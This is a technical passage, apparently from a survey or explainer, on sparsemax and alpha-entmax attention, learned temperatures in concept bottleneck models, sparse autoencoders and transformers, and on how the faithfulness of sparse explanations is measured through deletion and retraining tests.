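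| Items tied for the top | Sparsemax, T = 2 | α = 1.5, T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Sparsemax adds up the shortfalls, so 100 rivals count 100 times as much as one. With α = 1.5, they count only 10 times as much, because of the square root. Adjusting the temperature T can make the two functions agree for lists of one length, but they will then disagree for other lengths. A model that handles both short and long sentences will therefore select differently under the two functions at any temperature.

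An item that has just cleared the threshold also gets less weight when α is smaller. Its weight grows in proportion to its distance above θ under sparsemax, and to the square of that distance under α = 1.5. In the example, the fourth item's entry temperature differs between the two functions. About 6% above that temperature, the item has a weight of 0.014 under sparsemax and 0.001 under α = 1.5 (at T = 1.2). Lists from α = 1.5 can therefore end in several items that have almost no influence on the weighted sum. The zeros are still exact, but a reader may be tempted to drop these last items, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that sparse functions are meant to remove.

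In training, temperature divides the derivatives of all the weights by the same number, whereas changing α makes them depend on the weights themselves. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* notes that sparsemax has the same derivatives at weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5, 0), because they depend only on which items are in the support. The first weight responds to its own score at a rate of 0.5 in both cases. With α = 1.5, the rates are about 0.09 and 0.35, so the weights respond less as one item's weight approaches 1. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*, prove a general result about smoothness, which implies that the derivatives change without jumps for any α between 1 and 2. Under sparsemax, they jump whenever an item enters or leaves the support, whatever the temperature.

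Keeping both α and T fixed can cause problems when lists are much longer than those in training. No item more than T/(α − 1) points below the top score can get weight. Vasylenko and colleagues note that the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the length of the list, so a fixed T can make attention too narrow. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. On a task that required looking up stored values, α = 1.5 with a fixed temperature was right 66.8% of the time at 256 times the training length, compared with 80.2% for softmax. When reversing sequences of twice the training length, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 0% for softmax. A fixed setting can work well on one task and poorly on another, which is one reason to let the model learn its temperature.

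### When the scores adapt

The supports are nested only for fixed scores, and training changes the scores. Doubling both T and all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. A model that can freely rescale its scores can therefore reach the same weights at any fixed temperature, so the choice of T does not by itself determine how many items the trained model will use.

Temperature still affects the course of training, because items with zero weight get no training signal through the layer. Suppose each of the four items in the example has its own free score, and the error falls as the third item gets more weight. At T = 1, sparsemax starts with the first two items and keeps them, because the third has zero weight and its score never changes. With the same starting scores at T = 2, the third item starts with a weight of 0.15. Gradient descent raises its score and lowers those of the first two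 until the second item drops out, then the first, leaving all the weight on the third item, which the model at T = 1 never selects.

Real attention is usually less extreme, because the model cannot set each word's score independently. But the example shows that two models trained at different temperatures can choose different items, and that the shorter list can contain items missing from the longer one.

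The main comparisons of separately trained models do not show how often this happens in practice, because they report the number of selected items but not the overlap. Laha and colleagues trained a new model for each value of λ and found that attention over the test set became sparser as λ rose. They did not report whether the sparser models attended to a subset of the words that the less sparse models used.

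The same is true of the German-to-English models in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. For each translated word, these models gave weight to an average of 24.25 source words or word pieces under softmax, 5.55 under α = 1.5 and 3.75 under sparsemax. If the scores had been the same, every item selected by sparsemax would also have been selected with α = 1.5. But the models were trained separately, so the averages cannot show whether the selections overlapped in this way.

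The models used the same α for their output layer as for attention. With α = 1.5 in both places, they had the best BLEU score in all six translation directions tested. On the German-to-English task, varying only the attention α changed accuracy very little, while varying the output α had a much larger effect. Accuracy on this task therefore gives little reason to prefer one attention α over another, even though the choice changes how many words appear in the explanation.

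## What happens when the model learns how sparse to be?

Du and colleagues made the temperature of their Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model (FCBM) a learned parameter, and they write that this lets the model balance accuracy and interpretability automatically. In their experiments, though, they still set the average number of concepts per class by hand, and training determined which concepts those were. Other researchers have left the degree of sparsity entirely to training, and some attention heads in their models ended up giving weight to every word.

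### From concept texts to class weights

The final layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model is a table of weights, with a row for each concept and a column for each class. A new concept has no row, so adding one means training the layer again. Du and colleagues mention medicine, where researchers keep discovering new biomarkers. They replaced the table with a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as the weights of another network. The steps are:

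1. The language model GPT-3 lists concepts for each class: its key features, things that often appear with it, and broader categories it belongs to.
2. CLIP, a model that encodes images and texts as vectors in a shared space, turns each concept's text into a vector.
3. The hypernetwork turns each text vector into one raw weight per class. On ImageNet, that makes 1,000 raw weights for every concept.
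4. For each class, sparsemax takes the raw weights of all the concepts as its scores and sets most of them to zero.
5. The model multiplies an image's concept scores by the remaining weights and adds up the products to get a score for each class.

The concept scores in step 5 come from a separate network. Du and colleagues first train it to reproduce CLIP's similarity between each image and each concept text, then keep it fixed while they train the hypernetwork.

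The hypernetwork's size does not depend on the number of concepts, and it can process text that was not in its training data. When Du and colleagues swap in a new list of concepts, they shift and rescale the text vectors so that their mean and spread match those of the old list, then do the same to the raw weights. The second adjustment matters for sparsity because training fits T to raw weights with a particular spread. If the new weights were further apart, the same T would select fewer concepts.

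### What T does in this model

FCBM's sparsemax does not divide the scores by T. It makes the weights add up to T instead of 1:

$$w_i = \max(z_i - \theta,\ 0), \qquad \theta = \frac{\sum_{j \leq k} z_{(j)} - T}{k}$$

Here k is the number of selected concepts. This function equals T · sparsemax(z/T), so it selects the same items as ordinary sparsemax at temperature T and makes their weights T times as large. For the four scores used in earlier sections, the weights are:

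| T | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 1.2 | Score 0.3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 5 |

Raising T lifts all the selected weights by the same amount, and the differences between them stay equal to the differences between the scores.

None of the weights can be negative, which limits what an explanation can contain. In an ordinary linear layer, "webbed feet" could have a negative weight for "sparrow" and so count against it. In FCBM, webbed feet can count against a sparrow only indirectly, by raising the score of some other bird. (A selected concept whose own score is negative does lower the class's score, but that is evidence from a missing feature.)

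The paper contradicts itself about the effect of T. In the main text, Du and colleagues write that "higher temperatures lead to fewer active concepts", but the table shows that higher temperatures lead to more in their algorithm. The training procedure in their appendix is consistent with the algorithm, because it starts with many concepts and lowers T to remove most of them. The sentence in the main text is therefore almost certainly a slip, provided that their program follows the published algorithm. The usual convention is also that a higher temperature selects more, as in the documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.soft_select*, a softmax-based selector in PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept models.

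### What the gradient of T responds to

To train T, Du and colleagues need to know how the loss L changes when T changes. A small increase in T raises each selected weight by 1/|S| of that increase, where |S| is the number of selected concepts. For a single class, this gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Gradient descent therefore raises T if a little more weight on the selected concepts would, on average, reduce the loss. Concepts outside the support do not appear in the formula, so although raising T would let the next concept in, the gradient contains no information about whether that concept would help.

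The formula becomes easier to interpret once the loss is filled in. FCBM uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Let $P_c$ be the probability of class c, and let $m_c$ be the average score, in the current image, of the concepts selected for that class. If all classes share one T, adding up their contributions gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = m_y - \sum_c P_c\, m_c$$

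where y is the correct class. Suppose a model gives "crow" a probability of 0.8 and "sparrow" 0.2, and the selected concepts have average scores of 0.9 for crow and 0.3 for sparrow. The weighted average is 0.78. If the bird is a crow, the right-hand side is 0.12 and T goes up. If it is a sparrow, the right-hand side is −0.48 and T goes down by four times as much.

T tends to rise when the model is right and to fall when it is confidently wrong, because larger weights spread the class scores further apart and make the predictions more confident. The gradient adjusts T to control confidence, and the length of the list changes as a side effect. Du and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their equations, and it gives no reason to expect training to produce a list short enough for a person to read.

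### Who sets the sparsity

The loss has no term for sparsity, so Du and colleagues reduce the number of concepts with a schedule. At the start of training they repeatedly multiply T by a constant, which is 0.998 for their three smaller datasets and 0.92 for ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. At these rates, T halves about every 346 steps on the small datasets and every eight on the large ones. They explain that the model can learn quickly from many concepts first and concentrate on fewer later. The schedule stops when the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class, falls below a limit that they choose, which was 30 in the main experiments. The gradient updates T only after the schedule stops.

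The final counts suggest that the gradient did not change the sparsity much. Du and colleagues trained FCBM on five datasets with each of two image networks. Eight of the ten resulting models finished with an NEC between 28.7 and 29.7, just under the limit. The other two, both trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, finished at 27.0 and 23.2. If training had determined the sparsity, it would be a strange coincidence for datasets of 200 bird species, 365 kinds of scene and 1,000 kinds of object all to end up at about 29 concepts.

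Du and colleagues had a good reason for the limit, since they wanted to compare FCBM with other models at a similar NEC. But "learnable temperature" is a misleading description of how the lists came to be short. Because NEC is an average, training can decide how to share out the total among the classes. With the same T, a class whose top raw weights are close together gets a longer list than a class with a few weights well above the rest, so one species might use ten concepts and another 50.

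### Accuracy and ablations

The two image networks were ResNet50 and the larger ViT-L/14. On ImageNet, the accuracies were:

| Model | ResNet50 (%) | NEC | ViT-L/14 (%) | NEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, no limit | 73.14 | – | 84.11 | – |
| FCBM | 66.34 | 29.59 | 80.62 | 29.42 |
| LF-CBM | 66.03 | 26.00 | 79.70 | 29.52 |
| CF-CBM | 65.95 | 30.22 | 79.16 | 30.42 |

LF-CBM (2023) and CF-CBM (2024) are earlier concept bottleneck models that also get their concepts without human annotators. With ResNet50, FCBM's lead over LF-CBM is 0.31 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.34 across FCBM's three training runs, and FCBM used between three and four more concepts per class. The lead with ViT-L/14 is more convincing, at 0.92 points with almost the same NEC. Across all ten combinations, FCBM had the highest accuracy of the sparse models in eight and came second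 in two. Generating the weights from text and pruning them with sparsemax therefore did not lower accuracy compared with other sparse models, though the gap to the standard model remained.

Du and colleagues also tested FCBM with parts removed. One version had a fixed temperature. Another had no sparsemax and simply kept the 30 most effective concepts, which they call hard truncation. They tried each version with the original concepts and then with new lists from two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, without any further training. For ImageNet with ResNet50, the accuracies (%) were:

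| Version | Original concepts | DeepSeek-V3 concepts | GPT-4o concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full FCBM | 66.34 | 29.23 | 26.69 |
| Fixed temperature | 39.60 | 17.95 | 16.60 |
| Hard truncation | 61.50 | 17.79 | 16.92 |

Any of several differences between the full version and the fixed one could explain the drop from 66.34 to 39.60. The full version starts with many concepts and tightens gradually, a gradient adjusts its T, and it ends with an NEC just under 30. Du and colleagues report neither the fixed temperature nor the NEC it produced, so the drop is not strong evidence for learning the temperature.

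They attribute the loss to sparsity in the fixed version being "typically very low", which should mean that it used too many concepts. But in a separate test of the full model, accuracy rose slightly as they relaxed the NEC from 30 to 50, to 100 and to all the concepts, so using too many concepts seems unlikely to explain a loss of 27 points. If they meant that the fixed version used too few, the result shows only that the temperature was badly chosen. The size of the weights could also explain the loss. They add up to T, so fixing T also limits how far apart the class scores can be. A more informative comparison would run the same schedule down to an NEC of 30 and then freeze T. If accuracy stayed at 66%, the gradient would have contributed nothing.

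The comparison with hard truncation is better matched because both versions use about 30 concepts per class. Hard truncation was slightly better in two of the ten combinations with the original concepts, but far worse in others (50.95% against 63.92% for birds with ResNet50). It gives every class exactly 30 concepts, and Du and colleagues do not say whether they applied it during training or only afterwards. The bird experiment by Srivastava and colleagues showed that removing weights a network has learned to rely on can change many predictions.

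The clearest result in favour of the full version is that it did best in all 20 comparisons with unseen concepts. Its accuracy still fell sharply, from 64% to 18% for birds with ResNet50 and DeepSeek-V3's concept list. Du and colleagues report that the model can adapt after one more pass through the training data, and they advise caution with automatically generated concepts for fine-grained categories.

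They report no measure of faithfulness, and the only evidence about the explanations themselves is two examples. For a photograph of a campus, similar concepts were prominent with the original and new lists, such as "a central quad or lawn" and "a quad/lawn". For an indigo bunting, a blue bird, the model identified the right species with the original list, mainly from concepts related to "blue". DeepSeek-V3's list did not contain "blue", and with it the model chose the bay-breasted warbler. The missing concept is a plausible explanation for the mistake, but swapping the whole list changed every other concept too. Removing only "blue" from the original list would have been a better test.

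### When a learned temperature is redundant

If a model can freely rescale its scores, a learned T doesn't let it represent anything new. In attention, the standard case, a learned matrix produces each query. Halving every entry of that matrix halves all the scores, which has the same effect as doubling T. A single learned T for the whole attention head is therefore redundant, although it may change the speed or course of training.

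FCBM is different because its hypernetwork rescales its final output to a fixed length, which keeps every raw weight between −1 and 1. The hypernetwork can shorten a list by concentrating a concept's raw weights on fewer classes, but it cannot scale them all up together, whereas T can. T would have an effect even without this restriction, because it also sets the sum of the weights, and the concept scores they multiply are already fixed.

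A learned temperature can also be useful in attention if it varies between lists of scores in a way that the scores themselves cannot easily reproduce. A learned α is never fully redundant, because it changes the function's shape as well as its scale.

### Learning α in a transformer

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* trained translation models that learned a separate α for each attention head. These models had six layers, with eight heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation to the source. Each model therefore learned 144 values of α. Each α was computed as 1 + sigmoid(a), where a is a trainable number. The sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so α always stayed between 1, which gives softmax, and 2, which gives sparsemax.

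Training a requires the derivative of the weights with respect to α. Because α-entmax is defined as the solution to a maximisation problem, the derivation differentiates the conditions that the solution must satisfy. For α above 1 and an item with weight $p_i$, the result is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{(\alpha-1)^2}\Big[\,p_i - q_i + (\alpha-1)\,(h_i - q_i H)\Big]$$

where $h_i = -p_i \log p_i$, H is the sum of these terms over all items, and $q_i$ is $p_i^{2-\alpha}$ divided by the sum of the same power over the selected items. In the four-score example at α = 1.5, the three non-zero weights of 0.593, 0.270 and 0.137 have derivatives of about 0.27, −0.05 and −0.22. Raising α to 1.6 gives weights of 0.621, 0.265 and 0.114, as these derivatives predict. Training therefore raises a head's α when moving weight towards the top items would reduce the loss. For α below 2,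 an item with zero weight has a derivative of zero, so the gradient again ignores whatever the head has left out.

The heads started with random values of α. Most became denser at first, but some of these became sparser after about 1,000 steps. In one head, α fell to about 1.3 before ending close to 2. This is probably because, as the paper also suggests, spreading attention widely is safer while the network is still uncertain. FCBM's schedule imposes this dense-to-sparse order on all classes.

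By the end of training, the heads that attend to the source sentence had split into two groups, one near sparsemax and one between softmax and α = 1.5. Many heads gave weight to every available word, which was much rarer when α was fixed at 1.5. With no limit on the number of words and no sparsity term in the loss, training produced a mixture of sparse and dense heads, and the paper concludes that entirely sparse transformers may not be the best choice. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to read the attention weights as an explanation, because a dense head doesn't narrow the explanation to a few words.

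The effect on translation quality was small. The BLEU scores were:

| Attention | German–English | Japanese–English | Romanian–English | English–German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| Fixed α = 1.5 | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| Learned α | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

Learned α was best for two language pairs and fixed α for the other two. Learned α's largest gain over fixed α, about one point, came on the dataset with the most training sentences. Learning α slowed training to 75% of softmax's speed.

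A head's α does not by itself determine how many words the head selects. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* points out that the query and key matrices can rescale the scores, making attention sparser or denser at any α above 1. A head with α near 2 and small scores can select more words than one with α = 1.3 and large scores, so the number of words with non-zero weight is a more reliable measure of sparsity than α.

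### A temperature that depends on the input

Vasylenko and colleagues designed a learned temperature to fix the problem that α-entmax can become too narrow on long inputs. For independent scores from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest grows roughly in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of tokens. Their function, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on n:

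$$\text{ASEntmax}(z) = \alpha\text{-entmax}\big((\delta + \beta (\log n)^{\gamma})\, z\big)$$

The temperature is 1 divided by this factor. In each head, small learned functions compute β and γ from the attending token's vector. β is always positive, while γ can have either sign. As the input gets longer, the temperature falls if γ is positive and rises if γ is negative. When δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, this rise exactly cancels the growth of the gap.

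In the experiments, δ was 1, which makes the correction weaker. With β = 5 and γ = −0.5, for example, the temperature rises by a factor of 1.38, from 0.29 for 64 tokens to 0.40 for 65,536, while the expected gap between the scores grows by a factor of 1.63.

Unlike a single T per head, this temperature is not redundant. A model trained on sequences of 64 tokens cannot learn from them how its scores should change at 65,000, whereas the formula extends to any length. Heads also seem to need different settings. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a language model learn its own scale, the heads followed clearly different patterns, and a straight line in log n fitted many of them poorly, so they added the exponent γ.

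On the task of looking up stored values, replacing the fixed temperature with ASEntmax, still at α = 1.5, raised accuracy from 66.8% to 99.0% at 256 times the training length and from 9.3% to 95.3% at 1,024 times. At the longer length, softmax reached 3.0%, and softmax with a scale that grows with log n reached 26.7%.

ASEntmax also did far better at reversing and copying sequences, but one row of the fixed-temperature results may have been transcribed wrongly. The fixed-temperature accuracies for copying (99.0, 86.0, 28.5 and 0.2%) are identical to those for reversing, although the two rows cover different sequence lengths.

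The results for language models were more mixed. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. When the models had to find a passkey hidden in 16,000 tokens, the one with ASEntmax succeeded 97.4% of the time and the one with fixed α-entmax 1.2%. On a harder version with 8,000 tokens, the figures were 25.4% and 7.2%. The two models predicted the text of 16,000-token scientific papers almost equally well, with perplexities of 10.01 and 10.07 (lower is better). The adaptive temperature evidently matters most when a model has to retrieve one item from far away.

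These experiments measure task performance, not whether the selected tokens account for the output. The adaptive temperature also makes the selection a little harder to interpret. Because β and γ depend on the attending token, two tokens could have identical scores for all earlier tokens and still select different numbers of them. An earlier token can therefore get zero weight because of the attending token's temperature, even if it matched fairly well.

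### Sparse autoencoders without a sparsity setting

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal vectors as combinations of a few "concepts" from a large dictionary. Researchers inspect the concepts to find out what the other network represents. The designer usually has to control how many concepts are active, either by penalising activations or by keeping only the K highest for each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax to avoid having to choose a penalty or K.

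Their autoencoder is an attention layer. The vector to be explained provides the query, and each concept in the dictionary provides a key and a value through learned projections. Sparsemax turns the query-key scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the values is the reconstruction. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. The layer selects concepts separately for each input, unlike FCBM, which has a list for each class. With a dictionary of 49,152 concepts for CLIP's internal vectors, an average of 24 were active per input on ImageNet.

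The model learns a temperature in effect, even without a separate parameter for it, because the projections can scale the scores up or down. Wang and colleagues interpret the number of active concepts as a measure of how complex the input is, and show an image with six active concepts and a simpler one with two. But the number also depends on the length of the input vector. If one vector pointed in the same direction as another but was twice as long, all its scores would double, and sparsemax would select concepts as if the temperature had been halved. The longer vector could then have fewer active concepts without representing a simpler input.

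It is also unclear why training settles at 24, since the reconstruction error does not penalise long lists. Unselected concepts get no training signal through sparsemax, so the initial scale of the scores may be part of the reason. Training several copies from different initial scales would show whether they all end up near 24.

Wang and colleagues used the number as a guide for other autoencoders. They retrained two designs with K = 24 instead of the standard 32 and tested them on photographs of food. They rebuilt CLIP's internal vectors from only the few concepts most often active for each class, then checked whether CLIP could still classify the images. One design, which shares its active concepts across a batch of images, improved in all five settings. The other, which keeps exactly K for each image, improved in three and got worse in two, with accuracy falling from 8.6% to 1.0% when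 only one concept per class was used. K = 24 was often better than 32, but testing only two values cannot show that 24 was the best choice.

Most of the new design's benefit came from sparsemax rather than the attention layout. With ten concepts per class on ImageNet, a conventional autoencoder with a sparsity penalty reached 22.2%. Changing only the layout raised this to 24.1%, changing only the function to sparsemax raised it to 39.7%, and changing both raised it to 42.1%.

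This measure comes closer to faithfulness than accuracy alone, because it tests whether the selected concepts are enough for CLIP to classify images correctly. But it compares the predictions with the correct labels, not with CLIP's original predictions. On satellite images and photographs of textures, autoencoder reconstructions from ten or 50 concepts per class gave higher accuracy than CLIP's own vectors. Wang and colleagues attribute gains from using fewer concepts to the removal of noise. If so, that noise affected CLIP's original predictions, and an explanation that omits it does not fully account for them.

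## How can the faithfulness of a sparse explanation be measured?

Tests of faithfulness use the model's original prediction as the reference, even if that prediction was wrong. Most involve deleting part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight supporting text, defined the two most common measures. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the selected items. Then

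$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

where x \ r is the input without the selected items. Suppose a model calls a film review negative with a probability of 0.90. Given only the selected words, it puts the probability at 0.85, and given everything except those words, at 0.40. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50.

A lower sufficiency score is better because it means that the selected words almost reproduce the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness should be high, since a large value means that removing those words weakens the prediction. Both measures keep the class fixed, as the formal restatement in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit. In the example, the 0.40 is still the probability of "negative", although the model now favours "positive".

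Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree because of how a model combines words. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative if it contains "dull" or "tedious", and a review contains both. Selecting only "dull" gives a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, but also a comprehensiveness of 0, which is poor, because "tedious" remains when "dull" is removed. If another model's prediction depends on "not" and "funny" appearing together, selecting only "not" gives high comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency.

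A test of a sparse explanation has to delete items from the input itself. Deleting unselected items only from the list that sparsemax receives would give a sufficiency of exactly 0 for any model, so it would not test the claim about the input.

### Leave-one-out and gradient importance

Another group of tests scores the importance of each item and compares the scores with the explanation's weights. Leave-one-out deletes one item at a time and records how much the prediction changes, which takes one run of the model per item. Gradient importance uses the derivative of the output with respect to each item's input vector, which shows how fast the output changes when the vector changes slightly. Treviso and Martins use a common variant, the absolute value of the gradient multiplied by the vector. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all items.

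Researchers then check whether the weights and the importance scores rank the items similarly. One standard statistic is Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, because the importance scores can be wrong too. For example, a model might output a + b, capped at 1. If a and b are both 1, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each an importance of zero. The gradients are also zero, because a small change in a or b leaves the sum above the cap. But deleting both lowers the output to 0, so an explanation that gave weight to a and b would be right, even though both importance scores are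 zero.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers knew what was important to a model, they would not need to estimate it. They therefore have to check one imperfect measure against another, and the measures often conflict. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the explanations that do best on one measure, the share of words one must delete before the decision flips, may do worst on sufficiency. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers predicted which of two language models would show more faithful written reasoning. Measures based on gradients and entropy agreed with the prediction, but one based on masking parts of the text gave the opposite result.

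### Selection size and ties

Longer selections tend to score better on both deletion measures, because keeping more words usually brings the model closer to its original prediction and removing more words usually takes it further away. A comparison between a function that selects 20 words and one that selects four is therefore biased towards the first. An explanation that selects the whole input scores very well, even though it does not show which words the prediction depends on. Its sufficiency is 0, and its comprehensiveness is the full difference between the model's predictions for the original input and for an empty one.

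DeYoung and colleagues control for size in two ways. One keeps a fixed number of top-ranked words, equal to the average number that human annotators highlighted in the same dataset. The other averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Averaging works for softmax, which ranks every word, but less well for sparsemax. If sparsemax selects four words of a 200-word review, only the 1% level (two words) lies within its selection. Each of the other four levels includes at least six zero-weight words, which the explanation does not rank, so much of the average depends on how the program breaks ties.

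It is fairer to keep the sparse selection as it is and compare it with an equally long list from another method, input by input. A random list of the same length is also useful, because the raw scores depend on the underlying model. These are some of DeYoung and colleagues' averages for ordinary attention, for random orderings and for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of an input:

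| Data | Ordering | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the sentence pairs, attention did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness but clearly worse on sufficiency, so whether it appears better or worse than random depends on which measure is reported. LIME did best throughout, but it learns from altered inputs, so a test that alters inputs favours it.

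Ties also distort rank correlations. If three words out of 20 have non-zero weight, the other 17 tie at zero, so only 54 of the 190 pairs of words have an order. Even if all 54 agree with leave-one-out, Kendall's τ is only 54/190, or 0.28. A common correction for ties, τ-b, raises this to 0.53. Softmax weights have no such limit, so a lower correlation for sparse attention may be due to the ties.

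Leaving out the tied pairs removes the ceiling but also discards some evidence. The 17 words are tied because a sparse explanation gives them all zero weight, but if one of them has a very high leave-one-out score, that counts against the input claim. A simpler check that avoids most of these problems is to count how many of the three words with the highest leave-one-out scores are in the selection.

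### Inputs unlike the training data

When a model's confidence falls after part of its input is deleted, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliarity of the altered input. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

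This problem especially affects sparse explanations, because testing whether a four-word selection is sufficient means deleting nearly the whole text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the same warning about sufficiency in language models.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual form of this objection is too weak. They argue that for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in output, because nothing else differed. They object instead to what determines the new output. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester "deletes" the word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training, so the model's output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights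 and on settings chosen by its designers. The resulting importance score mostly doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, although people expect it to.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include cut-down inputs in training. For every training text, they added a copy that kept a random 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on cut-down texts by up to 22.9 points. The explanations also scored worse. They searched for the best selections of words by trying random ones, and the comprehensiveness of the best they found fell from 0.56 to 0.32 on a set of yes/no questions. On SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. They explain that when inputs are unusual to a model, it is easier to find selections that push its confidence to 0 or 1. Part of the change may be real, though, because a model that has learned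 to work from a random fraction of the words probably relies less on any particular ones.

Someone who cannot retrain the model can at least remove words in a way that disrupts it less. Hase and colleagues recommend hiding the words from the attention layers or replacing them with the mask token. On one sentiment dataset, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

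The problem also makes it possible to manipulate the scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because a selection, its remainder and a normal text are usually easy to tell apart, so a model can behave differently on each. Nonetheless, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes both measures as widely adopted.

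### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new model from scratch, and compare its accuracy with the original model's. Because the new model was trained on incomplete images, lower accuracy should mean that the deletion removed useful information. On this test, several popular gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings.

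Retraining can understate an input's importance when the original model selects features. Dong and Arık's model of house prices used the number of bathrooms and ignored the number of bedrooms. If a tester deleted the bathroom count and retrained, the new model could use the bedroom count instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and the bathroom count would look unimportant even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues therefore advise deleting the inputs that such a model ignores and then retraining. This is possible when the selection is fixed, but harder with attention, whose selection changes with the input.

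The retrained model can also learn from the deletion itself, such as from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. More fundamentally, the test measures how much information the deleted pixels held about the correct label, which may differ from what the original model used. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring importance maps before the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They attribute the gain to the shape of the deleted area. On bird photographs, the retrained model's accuracy was 71% after deleting a random half of the pixels, but 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same size.

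### Planted answers

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by building data in which they know which items matter. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model to it. They deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

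They conclude that retraining gives the correct verdict, but the example also shows why planted answers need care. All 16 features shared a common source of noise. A simpler case with the same structure has two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where z determines the label and η is noise. The second feature by itself contains no information about the label, but the best prediction is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise. A model that makes this prediction depends on $x_2$, so deleting $x_2$ without retraining damages it. The planted answer identifies which features are informative, but a faithful explanation has to identify which features the model uses.

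A stricter test uses texts made of random words, in which a single planted word determines each label. A model that labels new texts perfectly must be using that word. If its sparse attention gives the word zero weight and selects a neighbour instead, the input claim is false, perhaps because the encoder copied the information into the neighbour's vector. This test can expose an unfaithful method, but passing it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since real texts usually contain several overlapping clues, and those are the cases where the measures above have problems.

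### Concept explanations

Deletion is also common in tests of concepts. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Zhu and Luo (2026) present sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores as evidence that concepts shared by several image models are faithful. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject such tests in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce internal vectors unlike any the network normally computes.

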